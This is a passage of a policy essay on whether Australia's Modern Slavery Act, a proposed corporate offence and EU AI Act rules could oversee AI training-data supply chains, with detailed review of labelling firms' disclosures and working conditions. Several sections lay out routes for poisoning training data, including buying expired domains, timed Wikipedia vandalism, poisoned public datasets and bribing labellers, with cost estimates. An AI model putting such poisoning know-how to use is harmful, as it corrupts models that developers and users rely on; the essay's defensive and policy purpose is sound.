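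Prosecutors would then have to connect the abuse to something the company had bought. The paper gives the example of an electronics manufacturer whose supplier uses minerals from a region with credible reports of forced labour. The minerals have been blended, so nobody can tell which components contain minerals produced with forced labour. If the law required a link to a particular product, the prosecution would probably fail. The paper therefore suggests that it might be enough for the abuse to occur somewhere in the company's sourcing arrangements. Investigators could face a similar problem with a developer that mixes labels or text from many suppliers.

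The paper also considers requiring a link between the abuse and the company's own conduct. In its clearest example, a clothing retailer pushes its suppliers to accept such low prices and short deadlines that they can hardly meet them with lawful labour. A rule that the company must have caused or significantly contributed to the abuse might cover that retailer. It would be harder to apply to the paper's seafood importer, which knows that forced labour is common in the industry but never looks beyond its direct suppliers. To cover the importer, the law would probably have to include serious failures to act.

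The government has not decided whether prosecutors would have to prove the company's state of mind. Under absolute liability, which applies to the bribery offence, they wouldn't have to show that the company knew or should have known about the abuse. If they had to prove recklessness, they would need to show that the company was aware of a substantial risk and took it without justification. That requirement could reward companies for choosing not to learn about their suppliers.

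To use the reasonable-steps defence, a company would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account was more likely true than not. The court would consider the company's size and business, along with guidance that the minister would have to issue. The paper gives the example of a food company that investigates signs of forced labour, works with the supplier to fix the problems and improves its audits, but the supplier hides further abuse. The paper doesn't decide whether this company would be guilty, but the company's conduct is the kind that the defence is meant to encourage.

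The maximum penalty could be A$36.4 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if the benefit can't be calculated, 10 per cent of its annual turnover. The bribery offence uses whichever of these is greatest. If the new offence did the same, the turnover rule would matter only for companies with an annual turnover above A$364 million. Company directors wouldn't be liable under the offence itself.

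Under the proposed offence, a company that never checked its suppliers would be safe until somebody proved that slavery had occurred, whereas a regulator enforcing a due-diligence law can penalise a company for failing to check, even if nobody has found an abuse. Turnbull and colleagues expect the defence to lead companies to carry out some form of due diligence anyway, because they will want to be able to prove that they took reasonable steps. Phillips and colleagues warn that, without clear guidance, companies may avoid risky suppliers and regions instead of helping to improve conditions there.

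### The dispute over the reforms

Chris Evans, the Anti-Slavery Commissioner, had asked for a due-diligence law in January 2026. Under the proposal, organisations would have two years to prepare, and would then have to look for modern slavery, act on the most severe risks, give workers a way to complain and help remedy harm. A regulator could investigate on its own initiative and ask a court for civil penalties. Evans also wants the power to declare a product, service or industry high-risk, which companies would then have to take into account. In response to the July announcement, Evans said that criminal provisions sent "the right signal" but urged the government to go further, particularly on remedies for victims (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

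The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, opposes the new offence. Its chief executive, Bran Black, told Kelly's publication that the plan "adds mountains of paperwork" and that the government should focus on guidance and making the existing rules work. The council also wants officials to make better use of the statements they already collect and to bring Australia's requirements closer to those of other countries.

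Black also complained that the government hadn't consulted on the new penalties. This was fair for the criminal offence, which the consultations that ran from July 2025 to April 2026 didn't cover. But they did cover enforcement, and Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act reform government begins consultation* shows that the government had proposed civil penalties for failing to file a statement and for giving false information.

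The Attorney-General's Department's *Modern Slavery Act consultations*, a summary of the views of 630 participants, suggests more agreement than the public dispute implies. Participants broadly supported enforcement against clear failures, such as not filing a statement. They disagreed more about penalties for poor statements, which require a regulator to judge quality. They generally supported due diligence that follows international guidance, but some wanted flexible principles and others wanted detailed rules. Opinions were mixed on high-risk declarations, which some thought could damage the business relationships that companies need in order to fix problems.

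The consultation on the offence closed on 25 September 2026, the date announced in Rowland (2026), *Consultation to strengthen Australia's modern slavery framework*. No bill appears to have followed by early December. The consultation paper proposes giving companies 12 to 18 months to prepare after the law passes, so the offence is unlikely to apply before 2028.

New Zealand may have penalties sooner. Its Modern Slavery Bill would require annual statements and allow fines for companies that don't file them properly. It would also define modern slavery more broadly than Australia does, to include serious breaches of employment and safety law. A parliamentary committee returned the bill in October 2026 with amendments, including narrower liability for directors, according to Human Resources Director's *Modern Slavery Bill reported back* (2026).

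## The proposal to extend modern slavery reporting to AI data

Falk and Brown made their legal proposal in three paragraphs near the end of their 2023 paper. Companies that use AI and already report under the Modern Slavery Act might have to give details of the third parties "through which AI technologies are procured and produced". Companies that develop their own AI could report which data sets they trained it on and where the data came from. Falk and Brown saw this as a way to monitor AI supply chains, and thought knowing more about AI workforces would also help companies avoid modern slavery.

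How much the reports would reveal depends on a few undefined words. A bank that rents a chatbot could cover "procured" by naming the company that supplies it. To cover "produced", it might also have to name the developer, the firm that labelled the data and that firm's subcontractors. A developer could give the origin of its data as "the public web" or list every address it copied.

Falk and Brown don't say whether Parliament would have to amend the Act. It probably would, because none of the current criteria requires a company to name its suppliers or data sets. A company may already include these details as other relevant information, but it doesn't breach the Act by leaving them out. Falk and Brown also write that the Act requires companies to "identify and address modern slavery risks", but it only requires them to report what they do about those risks.

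They also recommended alignment with other countries' AI rules, more research on AI-related cyber threats, and oversight and transparency rules for training data, for which they pointed to Article 10 of the EU AI Act. Brandon How, the reporter who wrote *Use Modern Slavery Act for AI data oversight*, asked Falk, the centre's chief executive, whether the data set details revealed under the Act would be enough to meet the centre's aims. Falk replied that it was "up to government to work with industry to co-design guidance". This answer left open how much detail companies should give, which is the hardest part of the design.

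The proposal seems to have had little effect on policy. At the time, iTnews' *Poison pill a risk to AI* mentioned it in half a sentence. The Attorney-General's Department illustrated its August 2026 plans for a new offence with five fictional companies, in clothing, farming, food, electronics and seafood, and none of the examples involves AI. The concern about coerced labellers has lasted better than the proposal. The University of Sydney's *Modern slavery risks in the higher education sector* (2026) links to Falk and Brown's paper and warns that labellers may be coerced into corrupting AI. But it lists this risk under research and labellers' working conditions under purchasing, so a purchasing officer might well check the conditions without considering sabotage.

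Other organisations have each called for one half of the proposal. Guiao's submission for the Australia Institute, a think tank, *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability*, urged the government to make companies such as OpenAI and Google disclose their training data sets and sources, but did not rely on slavery law. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), from Germany's development agency, GIZ, supports mandatory disclosure and due diligence to protect data workers. It also finds purely national measures inadequate, a criticism that would apply to an Australian law acting alone. Australia's cyber security agencies have dealt with data security through advice, including guidance they issued with American, British and New Zealand agencies in May 2025, which Herrman describes in *AI Data Security in the Spotlight*. Separate parts of the Australian government still handle labour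 abuse and data security, the two issues Falk and Brown tried to bring together.

### The case for using the Act

Data labelling resembles the industries that modern slavery laws usually deal with, such as clothing and seafood. A developer pays a labelling firm, which may pass the work to smaller firms or hire people by the task. Each of these arrangements is a contract, so the developer can ask who does the work and make payment conditional on the answer.

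The workers are often vulnerable. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) puts their number in the millions and finds them concentrated in poorer countries with few jobs and high youth unemployment. GIZ also reports that many have very short contracts or no written terms, and that subcontracting leaves them outside national labour laws. The University of Sydney notes reports of indicators of forced labour and child labour in the AI supply chain. Such warning signs don't prove that a crime occurred, but modern slavery statements are supposed to cover them.

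Companies have disclosed little voluntarily. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, says that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used. SOMO had to piece the supply chain together from media reports, trade union statements and company publications.

The labour problem and the security problem also overlap. A worker whose manager is holding their passport or unpaid wages can hardly refuse an order to mislabel data, and would take a risk by reporting it. A complaints line that workers trust could bring in reports of both withheld pay and orders to mislabel data. Someone investigating either would want to know which subcontractor did the work. In *Human layer of AI*, a Thomson Reuters Institute article, Runyon makes the related argument that human rights checks and responsible contracts can protect labellers while ensuring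 data quality. Better conditions might also reduce rushed and careless labelling, for which there is much more evidence than for sabotage.

Under the Act, large companies already have staff who question suppliers and write the statements, which anyone can read online. If somebody discovered that a labelling firm had been selling corrupted labels, its customers' statements would show which other companies might have them. The amount of information would be manageable, since a developer with three labelling firms, each using four subcontractors, would have 15 names to report.

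Many large developers are foreign, and some may not have to report in Australia. But if hundreds of Australian companies asked the same developer to say who labelled its data, it might decide that publishing an answer was less trouble than refusing. A customer that got no answer could say so in its own statement. That would at least show which developers keep the information secret.

### What a statement would show about five attacks

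The case is weaker for data that nobody sold. On a broad reading of the government's guidance, a supply chain includes a picture copied from a website, because the picture contributes to the model. But the website's owner hasn't agreed to supply anything and may not know about the copying. For the new offence, the Attorney-General's Department has suggested covering "other inputs that form part of the corporation's sourcing arrangements". This doesn't settle whether copied data is covered, because a crawler usually collects pages without any arrangement with their owners.

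The table is based on assumptions that favor the proposal: Parliament has adopted it, and an AI developer names its data sets and contractors once a year. A company that only buys AI would have less to disclose.

| Route | Is there a supplier? | Would an annual statement name it? | Would naming it prevent or reveal the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought domain | Not in the usual sense; the closest is the publisher of the list of addresses | It would name the list, but not the domain or its new owner | No, because the name of the list stays the same when a domain changes hands |
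| Wikipedia edit | Wikimedia provides the snapshot, but a volunteer makes the edit | It would name Wikipedia, but not the editor | No, because a vandalised snapshot has the same source as a clean one |
| Poisoned public data set | The uploader, who may be anonymous | Probably, if it had to include small fine-tuning sets | It wouldn't prevent the attack, but could show who else used the data once someone had found the poison |
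| Model-written data | Yes, if the developer pays another company for it; no, if it uses its own model | It would probably name the other company, but not that company's sources | Rarely, though it could help to trace the effects of a model later found to be poisoned |
| Bribed labeller | Yes, the labelling firm and any subcontractors | It would name the firms, but not the worker | It wouldn't reveal the bribe, but could help to trace the firm's other customers |

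More detail in the statement would not solve the problem in the first two rows. To expose a bought domain, the developer would have to report who controlled each address on the day it downloaded the image. At 50 addresses to a page, the list for LAION-400M alone would fill 8 million pages. For Wikipedia, the developer could add the date of the snapshot, and an investigator could then look for vandalism in that version, but a reader of the statement still couldn't tell whether there was any.

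Naming sources is more useful for data sets and models that several developers share. If researchers found poison in a public data set, they could search the register and warn the companies that had used it. They would need to know which version each company used, since a company may have downloaded the data before the attacker changed it. Researchers could usually trace model-written data only as far as the company that sold it.

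The Act would therefore work best for labelling, where there are contracts and fairly few firms. But nobody has documented an attack through paid labellers, whereas researchers have shown that attackers could use expired domains to poison training data.

### Bribery is not slavery

Even for labelling, the Act is a poor fit for the scenario that worried Falk and Brown, in which attackers use "financial incentives" to get labels changed. Under Australian criminal law, labour is forced if a worker is not free to stop working or to leave because of coercion, threats or deception. A labeller who takes a bribe is still free to do both. A labeller whom an outsider threatens into changing some labels may be too, although the threat could be a different crime.

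The Act does cover workers who are trapped by debt or a confiscated passport, including those whose boss orders them to label data falsely. Trapping workers makes poisoning easier, but the company would have to report only the risk that workers were trapped, whether or not anyone had falsified a label.

Supporters can reply that companies have to report risks even if nobody has found an enslaved labeller. If companies then reduced debt bondage and wage withholding, attackers would have fewer workers they could force to cooperate. This is a good reason to include labelling firms in modern slavery statements, but reporting does little to stop a well-paid manager from accepting a bribe and changing thousands of labels after the workers have finished. Falk and Brown worried more about attackers putting pressure on corrupt officials than about attackers coercing workers directly.

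Companies' modern slavery checks aren't designed to find that manager. Under the due-diligence law that the Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner proposes, companies would deal first with the most severe and likely harm to people. At a labelling firm, that would probably be withheld wages or exposure to traumatic material. Parliament could add a separate duty to report on the integrity of training data, but its only connection to slavery would be that companies reported on both in the same document.

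### Yearly reports come too late

Suppose a developer downloads poisoned images on 1 July 2025, the first day of its financial year. Its statement isn't due until 31 December 2026, 18 months later. An attacker who registered the domain for one year could have let it lapse by then. Vandalism timed for a Wikipedia snapshot needs to last only minutes or hours.

A prose statement also leaves out most of what an investigator needs, such as hashes, download times and the names of the people who handled each file. It covers the whole company, including purchases such as office cleaning and staff uniforms, so training data might get only a paragraph.

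It is also unclear whether more reporting would improve labellers' lives. Re:Structure Lab's *Beyond Paper Compliance* (2026), a research brief on forced labour, concludes that disclosure and due-diligence measures in Britain, Australia and the EU have not fundamentally reduced exploitation. This conclusion goes further than the Australian review's and suggests that a due-diligence duty wouldn't be enough on its own either.

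To address the lack of detail in the statement, a developer could keep detailed records separately for a regulator to inspect when necessary. The statement would declare which records the developer holds, who keeps them and for how long. The Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner has proposed a similar approach for labour conditions, though not for security. Companies would keep records to show compliance, and a regulator could request information. A record of which subcontractor's workers labelled which data could help both a labour inspector and a security team.

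Delay is harder to fix, but it matters less for some kinds of supplier. A contract with a labelling firm may last for years, so last year's list of firms is still informative, whereas a list of web addresses may be out of date before the company publishes it.

### A published list can help attackers

Attackers can use a public record of where training data comes from to choose what to poison. Falk and Brown quote Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains, which warns that publishing a data set as an index, or as regular snapshots, "allows an attacker to know with certainty what web content to poison". Four pages later, Falk and Brown suggest that developers report the origin of their data, but they don't discuss how this conflicts with the warning.

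The danger of disclosing data sources depends on how much detail the developer gives. An attacker learns almost nothing new from a statement that a developer used Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but can use a list of the exact addresses it plans to download again next year to work out which domains to watch and buy. Hashes reduce the risk, but they don't help if the developer wants the latest version of a page.

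Developers could give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary. This would require an amendment to the Act, because the minister must publish every statement that meets its requirements. The regulator would also need staff who understand training data, and its files would be worth stealing because they would describe many developers' data sources. Confidential reports would also remove the public pressure that a reporting law relies on, because investors and campaigners couldn't compare the details.

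An attacker who knows the names of labelling firms knows whom to bribe, but SOMO identified many of these firms from public sources, and an intelligence service could presumably do at least as well. Keeping the names secret therefore gives little protection against a capable attacker, and it makes it harder for unions, journalists and the workers themselves to find out which company is ultimately responsible. It would make more sense to publish the firms' names and keep detailed lists of web addresses confidential.

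### Suspicion without evidence

Falk and Brown point to corruption among officials in the four labelling countries they name (Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela) and to Russian and Chinese interests in Africa and South America. They hypothesise that foreign powers could use such countries to corrupt AI data, but state that they have no evidence of this happening there.

The argument has several gaps. Corruption among public officials is weak evidence about people who label data for private firms. Russian arms sales or Chinese loans don't give either government access to a labelling office. The Philippines, which has by far the largest labelling workforce mentioned in the paper, is outside the two regions where Falk and Brown describe this foreign influence. An insider at a company's headquarters could also do as much damage with less effort. The ByteDance intern who disrupted model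 training, apparently without poisoning any data, worked for the developer rather than a distant contractor.

If companies took the suspicion seriously, they might move work out of those countries or watch labellers more closely. Workers would then lose income or privacy because of an attack that nobody has shown to have happened. Many already work under what GIZ describes as intensive management by algorithm. Falk and Brown's proposal contains no protection against such reactions, although they call worker exploitation an ethical problem and want research into ways to end unethical labelling practices.

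A fairer version of the proposal would apply the same security checks to everyone who can change training data, including engineers and managers in rich countries. It would treat a coerced labeller as a victim who may need protection, and it would base claims about a country's labour conditions on direct evidence. The Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner wants any due-diligence law to include safeguards for small suppliers and suppliers in poorer countries. He also wants companies to work with a supplier on the causes of a problem instead of just ending the contract.

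### Guidance, high-risk declarations and the proposed offence

Guidance, which Falk favoured, is the easiest change to make. The government could tell companies to treat data labelling as part of their supply chains. It could also suggest that they ask AI vendors who labelled the data, in which countries and through which subcontractors, and whether workers can complain to someone other than their manager. These questions fit the existing Act because they concern the risk of modern slavery, but a question about the hashes in a training set doesn't fit it. Guidance also can't require vendors to answer.

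The commissioner's proposed power to declare a product, service or industry high-risk would go further. The commissioner could declare data labelling high-risk, either everywhere or in particular countries, but could not single out a firm. The criteria might include how severe the harm is and how common the signs of forced labour are. A declaration would have to rest on labour conditions, because a theory about foreign sabotage would not meet these criteria. The commissioner would publish brief reasons for each declaration and review it at least every two years. Each declaration would expire after three years unless renewed.

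Companies would have to explain in their statements how they had considered the declaration and what they had done in response. They could still give other risks more attention. A supermarket that rents one chatbot might reasonably focus more on its seafood suppliers, but a developer that pays thousands of labellers would find it hard to justify putting other risks first.

In the Attorney-General's Department's consultations, some participants warned that declarations could add paperwork and distract from more serious risks. Others thought declarations would work best with an import ban, but a ban would do little about data labelling. A declaration that named particular countries could also revive the suspicion towards workers there, even if the evidence concerned only their employers.

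The proposed offence of failing to prevent modern slavery would give developers a stronger reason to act, if Parliament passes it. If prosecutors proved that a labelling subcontractor used forced labour, a developer with revenue above A$100 million could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps, such as identifying its subcontractors and investigating complaints. Turnbull and colleagues expect what counts as reasonable to depend on the risk factors involved. The commissioner suggests that a due-diligence law weigh a company's size, how close it is to the problem, what it should have known and what prevention would cost. On those factors, a court would expect much more from a developer that hires labellers than from a bank several contracts away.

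The developer's own deadlines could count against it. Runyon reports that buyers' timelines push labellers into overtime, and the clothing retailer in the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper creates similar pressure. Overtime alone isn't forced labour, but a developer that ignored signs of coercion while demanding faster work would find it hard to defend its conduct.

An investigation into forced labour might also uncover tampering. The department has asked whether to allow deferred prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid a trial if it meets certain conditions. It expects these could give investigators access to records held overseas, where a foreign labelling firm would keep its lists of workers and tasks. But the police would need grounds to suspect modern slavery before investigating. If labellers took bribes to change labels but worked freely and for fair pay,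 the offence wouldn't apply.

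## What data-labelling companies and AI buyers report now

Some companies that sell labelled data already file modern slavery statements, which provide a rough test of Falk and Brown's proposal. The test is incomplete because reporting under the Act covers workers but not yet where data came from. Still, a labelling company's statement shows how much the public can learn from this kind of reporting when nearly the whole supply chain consists of labellers.

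### Appen's statements

Appen, the Australian-listed company that checks its labellers with hidden test questions, sells training data to some of the world's largest technology companies. In February 2026 it forecast revenue of US$270 million to US$300 million for the year (Appen 2026), well above the Act's threshold of A$100 million.

In its statement for 2024, Appen describes a crowd of more than a million contractors in over 200 countries and territories, who make up most of its supply chain. It considers the risk of modern slavery "relatively low" because of where its suppliers are, what they do and how technical the business is. It says its secure facilities and highly qualified workforce also reduce the risk. Secure facilities protect clients' data, but they don't stop an employer from withholding wages, and the crowd works outside them.

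Appen names the Philippines, China, India and potentially Vietnam as higher-risk locations for its facilities, but doesn't identify higher-risk locations for its crowd. In its financial results for the same year, Appen (2025) marked the number of countries as "self-reported", a caveat it left out of the modern slavery statement. If this means that contractors state their own location and nobody checks, the company can't be sure how many of them work in high-risk countries.

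The company also reports that it "identified and addressed one instance of possible modern slavery" in 2024. It doesn't say what happened, in which country, how it found out or what became of the worker. One possible case among a million people seems more likely to mean that Appen has few ways of finding cases than that conditions are very good, since it was still planning a programme to screen and audit its suppliers.

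Appen's only description of the data itself is that contractors collect, classify, translate, review and label it. It names no data set, client or subcontractor, so a reader couldn't trace a batch of corrupted labels any further than Appen. It also doesn't mention its checks on labels. Two of the measures it describes could still help against tampering. It trains staff on an anti-bribery policy, and crowd workers can anonymously report illegal or unethical conduct, which would include an offer of money to change labels.

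The statement is dated 24 February 2026, almost 14 months after the end of the year it covers and nearly eight months after the legal deadline. Appen may have filed an earlier version. If so, the Act required it to describe what it had changed, and the document does not do this.

Appen's statement for 2025 has the same date and almost the same text. Appen added Singapore to its list of subsidiaries and removed the sentence about the possible case, without saying whether it had found any cases in 2025. The supplier programme was still a plan, as it had been in the statement for 2021, which Appen signed in August 2022. The company had therefore been promising much the same programme for three and a half years.

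The older statement was also more informative. Appen stated that it had found no cases, explained that most crowd workers didn't come through an agency, and set a goal of paying above the minimum wage in every market. The later statements mention only "fair pay". Appen's statements became shorter and vaguer even though large listed companies as a group have earned better grades for theirs over the years.

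Appen signed its modern slavery statement a month before the Australian government's new guidance ruled out bare assertions of low risk. The UK government's guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*, states more bluntly that businesses that aren't identifying risks and cases "are probably not looking hard enough". Appen's statements are nonetheless on Australia's Modern Slavery Register. According to its own notice, the register rejects only statements without proper approval and signature.

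### What outsiders learned about the same company

7 News' *Australia* (2025) summarises complaints from data labellers in Nairobi that Australian television broadcast in June 2025. The workers said Appen had asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents. Appen's reply also addresses complaints about unclear project information, minimum amounts for withdrawing pay, and a contributor allegedly locked out of his account for talking to the journalists. The summary names three labellers but doesn't give the number interviewed, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

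Its headline refers to modern slavery, but most of these allegations are about poor pay and unfair treatment. A withdrawal limit or a blocked account could keep someone from leaving by holding back their earnings, but it isn't clear from the summary whether this happened.

Appen replied that its base rate in Kenya was US$2 an hour, compared with a legal minimum of US$0.73, and that payment providers set the withdrawal limits. When the journalists asked how it could guarantee an hourly rate while paying by the task, Appen gave no clear answer. It also said that contributors to image projects must give informed consent, but didn't explain what form the consent takes.

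To rebut the claim about the locked account, Appen listed the dates when the contributor had logged in. The list has a gap of more than nine weeks, from 25 March to 30 May 2025, so he could have been locked out temporarily, or he may just not have logged in. The list also shows that Appen could still look up one contractor's activity nine months after his first login, and an investigator looking for a group of dishonest labellers would want records like these.

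Appen also said in its reply that it deletes all data after delivering it, because the client owns the copyright. If somebody later suspected poisoning, only the client would have the labels, and Appen would have to match its remaining records to them. The company didn't say whether it keeps a list of who labelled each item. It also refused to name its clients, citing confidentiality.

The broadcast revealed a pay rate, a policy on deleting data and evidence of detailed login records, none of which appears in the three modern slavery statements. Appen doesn't mention the allegations in its statement for 2025, the year of the broadcast.

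Fairwork (2025), a labour research project based at the University of Oxford, had much better access. It assessed Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, between September 2024 and October 2025, with the company's agreement. Researchers visited the site, examined management's documents, interviewed 14 workers for about an hour each and received 129 valid survey responses from a workforce of roughly 1,400. Participants volunteered, so the survey percentages may not represent the whole office, and they don't describe the remote crowd workers, who have different contracts.

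Fairwork gave Appen 4 points out of 10. The company earned one for paying the local minimum wage, two for fair management and one for giving workers a collective voice. It earned none for working conditions or contracts. A missing point means Fairwork didn't have enough evidence to award it, and doesn't prove a violation.

Workers earned about 16,200 pesos (US$278) a month. In the survey, 57 per cent said they worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. Workers' contracts lasted as long as a client's project, and when work ran out Appen put them on unpaid leave. Management said the leave usually lasted no more than a week, but one worker described months without pay. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked there for three years or more, yet Appen didn't offer them permanent contracts.

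This kind of insecurity could make a worker vulnerable to pressure, though it doesn't amount to modern slavery and Fairwork doesn't call it that. Appen doesn't mention it when it asserts that the risk is low.

Fairwork lists 15 changes that Appen made during the assessment. Content moderators, who review disturbing material, got ten extra days of paid leave a year and more counselling. Appen set up a monthly forum for workers, stopped using a monitoring program that could record their screens, and removed trade union membership from the list of personal data it said it might collect. Some of these changes followed directly from talks with Fairwork. The programme for moderators began in the same month as the researchers' visit, so Appen may have planned it before the visit.

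A modern slavery statement should describe actions like these, and they would have made Appen look better, but Appen left them out of its statements for both 2024 and 2025. The assessment, which used interviews and follow-up questions, produced specific findings and probably some improvements, while Appen's statements under the Act were nearly the same page of text in both years. This supports those who want due diligence instead of more reporting, although Appen had agreed to the assessment and a less willing company might not have cooperated.

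### Scale AI, Google and other developers

Scale AI, Appen's large American competitor, reports under the British Act. In its statement for 2024, it rates ordinary purchases as very low risk and the work of the hundreds of thousands of people who produce and label data as "low-to-moderate" risk. Some of these contributors work through outsourcing firms, and others through Scale AI's own platforms. The company says it can audit the outsourcing firms, compares its pay with living-wage data and may check contributors' identities to keep out children.

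This is a better description of labelling than Appen's, because it explains how people get the work and which checks apply to each route. But Scale AI doesn't name the outsourcing firms or say how many audits it carried out, what they found or how many complaints it received. It also doesn't mention the gibberish that contractors submitted on its Google project, which the British Act gave it no reason to disclose. Scale AI presents identity checks only as a labour safeguard. Besides helping to prevent child labour, they could improve data quality by making it harder for one person to vote several times through different accounts.

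Google's *2025 Statement Against Modern Slavery*, signed in May 2026, covers its Australian subsidiaries and the British company behind Google DeepMind, which develops its AI models. It lists the chatbot Gemini among Google's products but does not mention data labelling. The risks it discusses are mainly in electronics, mining, food service, cleaning and security guarding.

Google's suppliers underwent 236 on-site audits in 2025. Auditors found suppliers that kept workers' identity documents, charged them recruitment fees, delayed their wages or had them work more than 60 hours a week. At one location, a supplier restricted workers' movement. Audits can therefore detect conditions that would leave a labeller open to coercion. Google says it audits suppliers of its "extended workforce", which includes contractors and suppliers' employees. Some of the audits may have covered labelling firms,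 but readers can't tell. Google also has a programme to trace hardware components beyond its direct suppliers, but describes nothing similar for data.

An Australian company could not find out from these documents who labelled the data behind Gemini, because Google doesn't name its labelling firms and Appen doesn't name its clients. The best public link between Google and Appen is in Appen's financial reporting, where Appen had to explain to investors how the end of its Google contract in 2024 affected its results.

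| Statement | Signed after year-end | Labelling work | Figures on audits or cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appen, 2024 | Almost 14 months | Over a million contractors; risk "relatively low" | One possible case |
| Appen, 2025 | Under 2 months | Almost the same text | None |
| Scale AI, 2024 | Almost 11 months | Hundreds of thousands of contributors; risk "low-to-moderate" | None |
| Google, 2025 | Under 5 months | Not mentioned | 236 audits, with the types of violation found |

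None of the four documents covers the origin or integrity of training data. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* (2025), which is also its statement under the Australian and British Acts, comes closer, though only in passing. It describes a plan to use anonymised video from Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with volunteers, to make Microsoft's AI models better at describing scenes. This names a source of AI data in a modern slavery statement, as Falk and Brown wanted. But Microsoft included it as an example of its accessibility work, and a company that chooses which sources to mention will naturally choose the ones that reflect well on it.

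OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) found that OpenAI had a code of conduct for suppliers but published no meaningful data on whether they followed it, and that Anthropic had no readily apparent code. No modern slavery statement from either company is easy to find, though one may exist. Either company might also fall outside the Australian Act if its local subsidiary earns too little.

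Johnston argues that the customers of such companies could fill part of the gap. The insurer Allianz gives its employees a customised version of ChatGPT, and if a court considered the tool necessary to its services, German law would require Allianz to look into OpenAI's supply chain. Thomson Reuters advises buyers of labelling to map every tier of subcontractors and to examine their own rates, deadlines and payment terms. A company that hires labellers can write these checks into its contracts. An insurer that buys access to a finished chatbot has much less leverage and may never learn the names of the labelling firms.

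### One buyer that lists coerced labelling as a risk

The clearest sign of Falk and Brown's idea in practice is the three-page risk paper from the University of Sydney, which covers buying AI software, doing AI research and working with AI companies. The paper warns against continuously training image generators on "live, unvalidated data streams", which attackers could poison, and then warns about coerced labellers.

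The paper relies on other people's investigations for labellers' working conditions. It links to *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, a 2025 report by the labour rights organisation Equidem on content moderators and data labellers, and to a *Wired* article about children who label data. It lists low pay, excessive hours, psychological harm and fear of speaking up, based on sources like these. These sources document harm to workers, but they don't show that anyone coerced a labeller into sabotage.

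The paper includes no questions for staff to ask a supplier about tampering, and its one case study concerns facial recognition technology that a partner sells to foreign governments. Reading it may lead a researcher to think about labellers when choosing a data set, but the paper doesn't show that the university has questioned any supplier about labellers or turned down a purchase.

### Do poor conditions lead to bad labels?

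It seems plausible that exhausted or badly paid people label less accurately, but no published study appears to have measured this in commercial AI labelling. Fairwork studied working conditions and didn't test the labels. Its interviews do show how pressure can make records of workers' activity inaccurate. On some projects, Appen counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity, and those who accumulated too much idle time missed their targets. One worker, whom Fairwork calls Marites, said "we ask other annotators to hit our mouse just to go to the toilet".

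Moving the mouse falsified a record of working time, not a label, but it shows that colleagues cooperated to defeat a check they considered unreasonable. Similar cooperation could defeat hidden test questions. A fifth of the workers surveyed struggled to meet their targets and were reprimanded when they failed, which gives them a reason to hurry through difficult items.

Pressure on workers can also encourage accuracy. Workers in Imus feared that a dissatisfied client would end a project and leave them without pay, so they had a strong reason to label accurately. Some measures that protect workers could reduce accuracy. Appen lets moderators blur disturbing images, but they have to remove the blur when it prevents them from judging the content. One moderator said that after daily exposure, graphic material "became normal to us". A moderator who is used to violence might rate it as milder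 than a newcomer would, although Fairwork didn't test for that.

A labelling company could test fairly easily whether activity targets affect accuracy. It already measures how each worker performs on test questions, so it could relax the targets for a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare accuracy afterwards. Appen's improved appeals process might help too, because workers can now contest the quality audits that affect their scores, and some appeals will show that the auditor was wrong and the label was right.

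There is even less evidence about sabotage, because nobody has confirmed a case among paid labellers. Low wages do make bribery cheap. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 33 people in a team of 100. Paying each of them a month's wages at the Imus rate would cost about US$9,200, though bribing one manager would still be simpler.

Whether workers would report tampering depends on how safe they feel. Another worker in Imus, called Carlos in the report, described "a fear of speaking up" and said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. Appen has an anonymous hotline, and other workers described their managers as supportive. But some of Carlos's colleagues might well keep quiet if they noticed a supervisor changing finished labels.

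## Laws that regulate training data directly

Some laws directly regulate training data or the security of AI systems, so they don't depend on the link to forced labour that limits the Modern Slavery Act. The article of the European Union's AI Act that names data poisoning as a threat won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Disclosure duties are already in force in the EU and California, but the resulting summaries are too general to trace an attack. China has the most specific rules on labelling, though their main purpose is to control what chatbots say.

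### The EU's postponed duties on data and poisoning

The AI Act's most detailed data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, and safety components in transport and surgical robots. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful or popular.

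Article 10 will require a company that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, to manage where its training data comes from, how it is collected, and how people label and clean it. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this standard difficult to meet, but not impossible, because of qualifiers like these.

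Article 15 will require the company to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks on its training data and on ready-made components such as a downloaded checkpoint. Courts may have to decide whether this covers insiders, because the article generally aims to resist "unauthorised third parties" and a bribed labeller has permission to work on the data. The specific requirement on poisoning doesn't repeat that phrase, so it probably covers insiders too, but no court has had reason to rule on it.

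The company will have to keep technical documentation on where its data came from and how the data was labelled. Regulators will be able to inspect that documentation and the data sets, while customers will receive much less information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

In principle, these two articles could cover every route by which poison enters training data, but only for systems with a listed use. They are harder to apply if the CV company builds its product on another company's chatbot, because that company did the pretraining. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, so the CV company's knowledge of the pretraining data will depend on its bargaining power.

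These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

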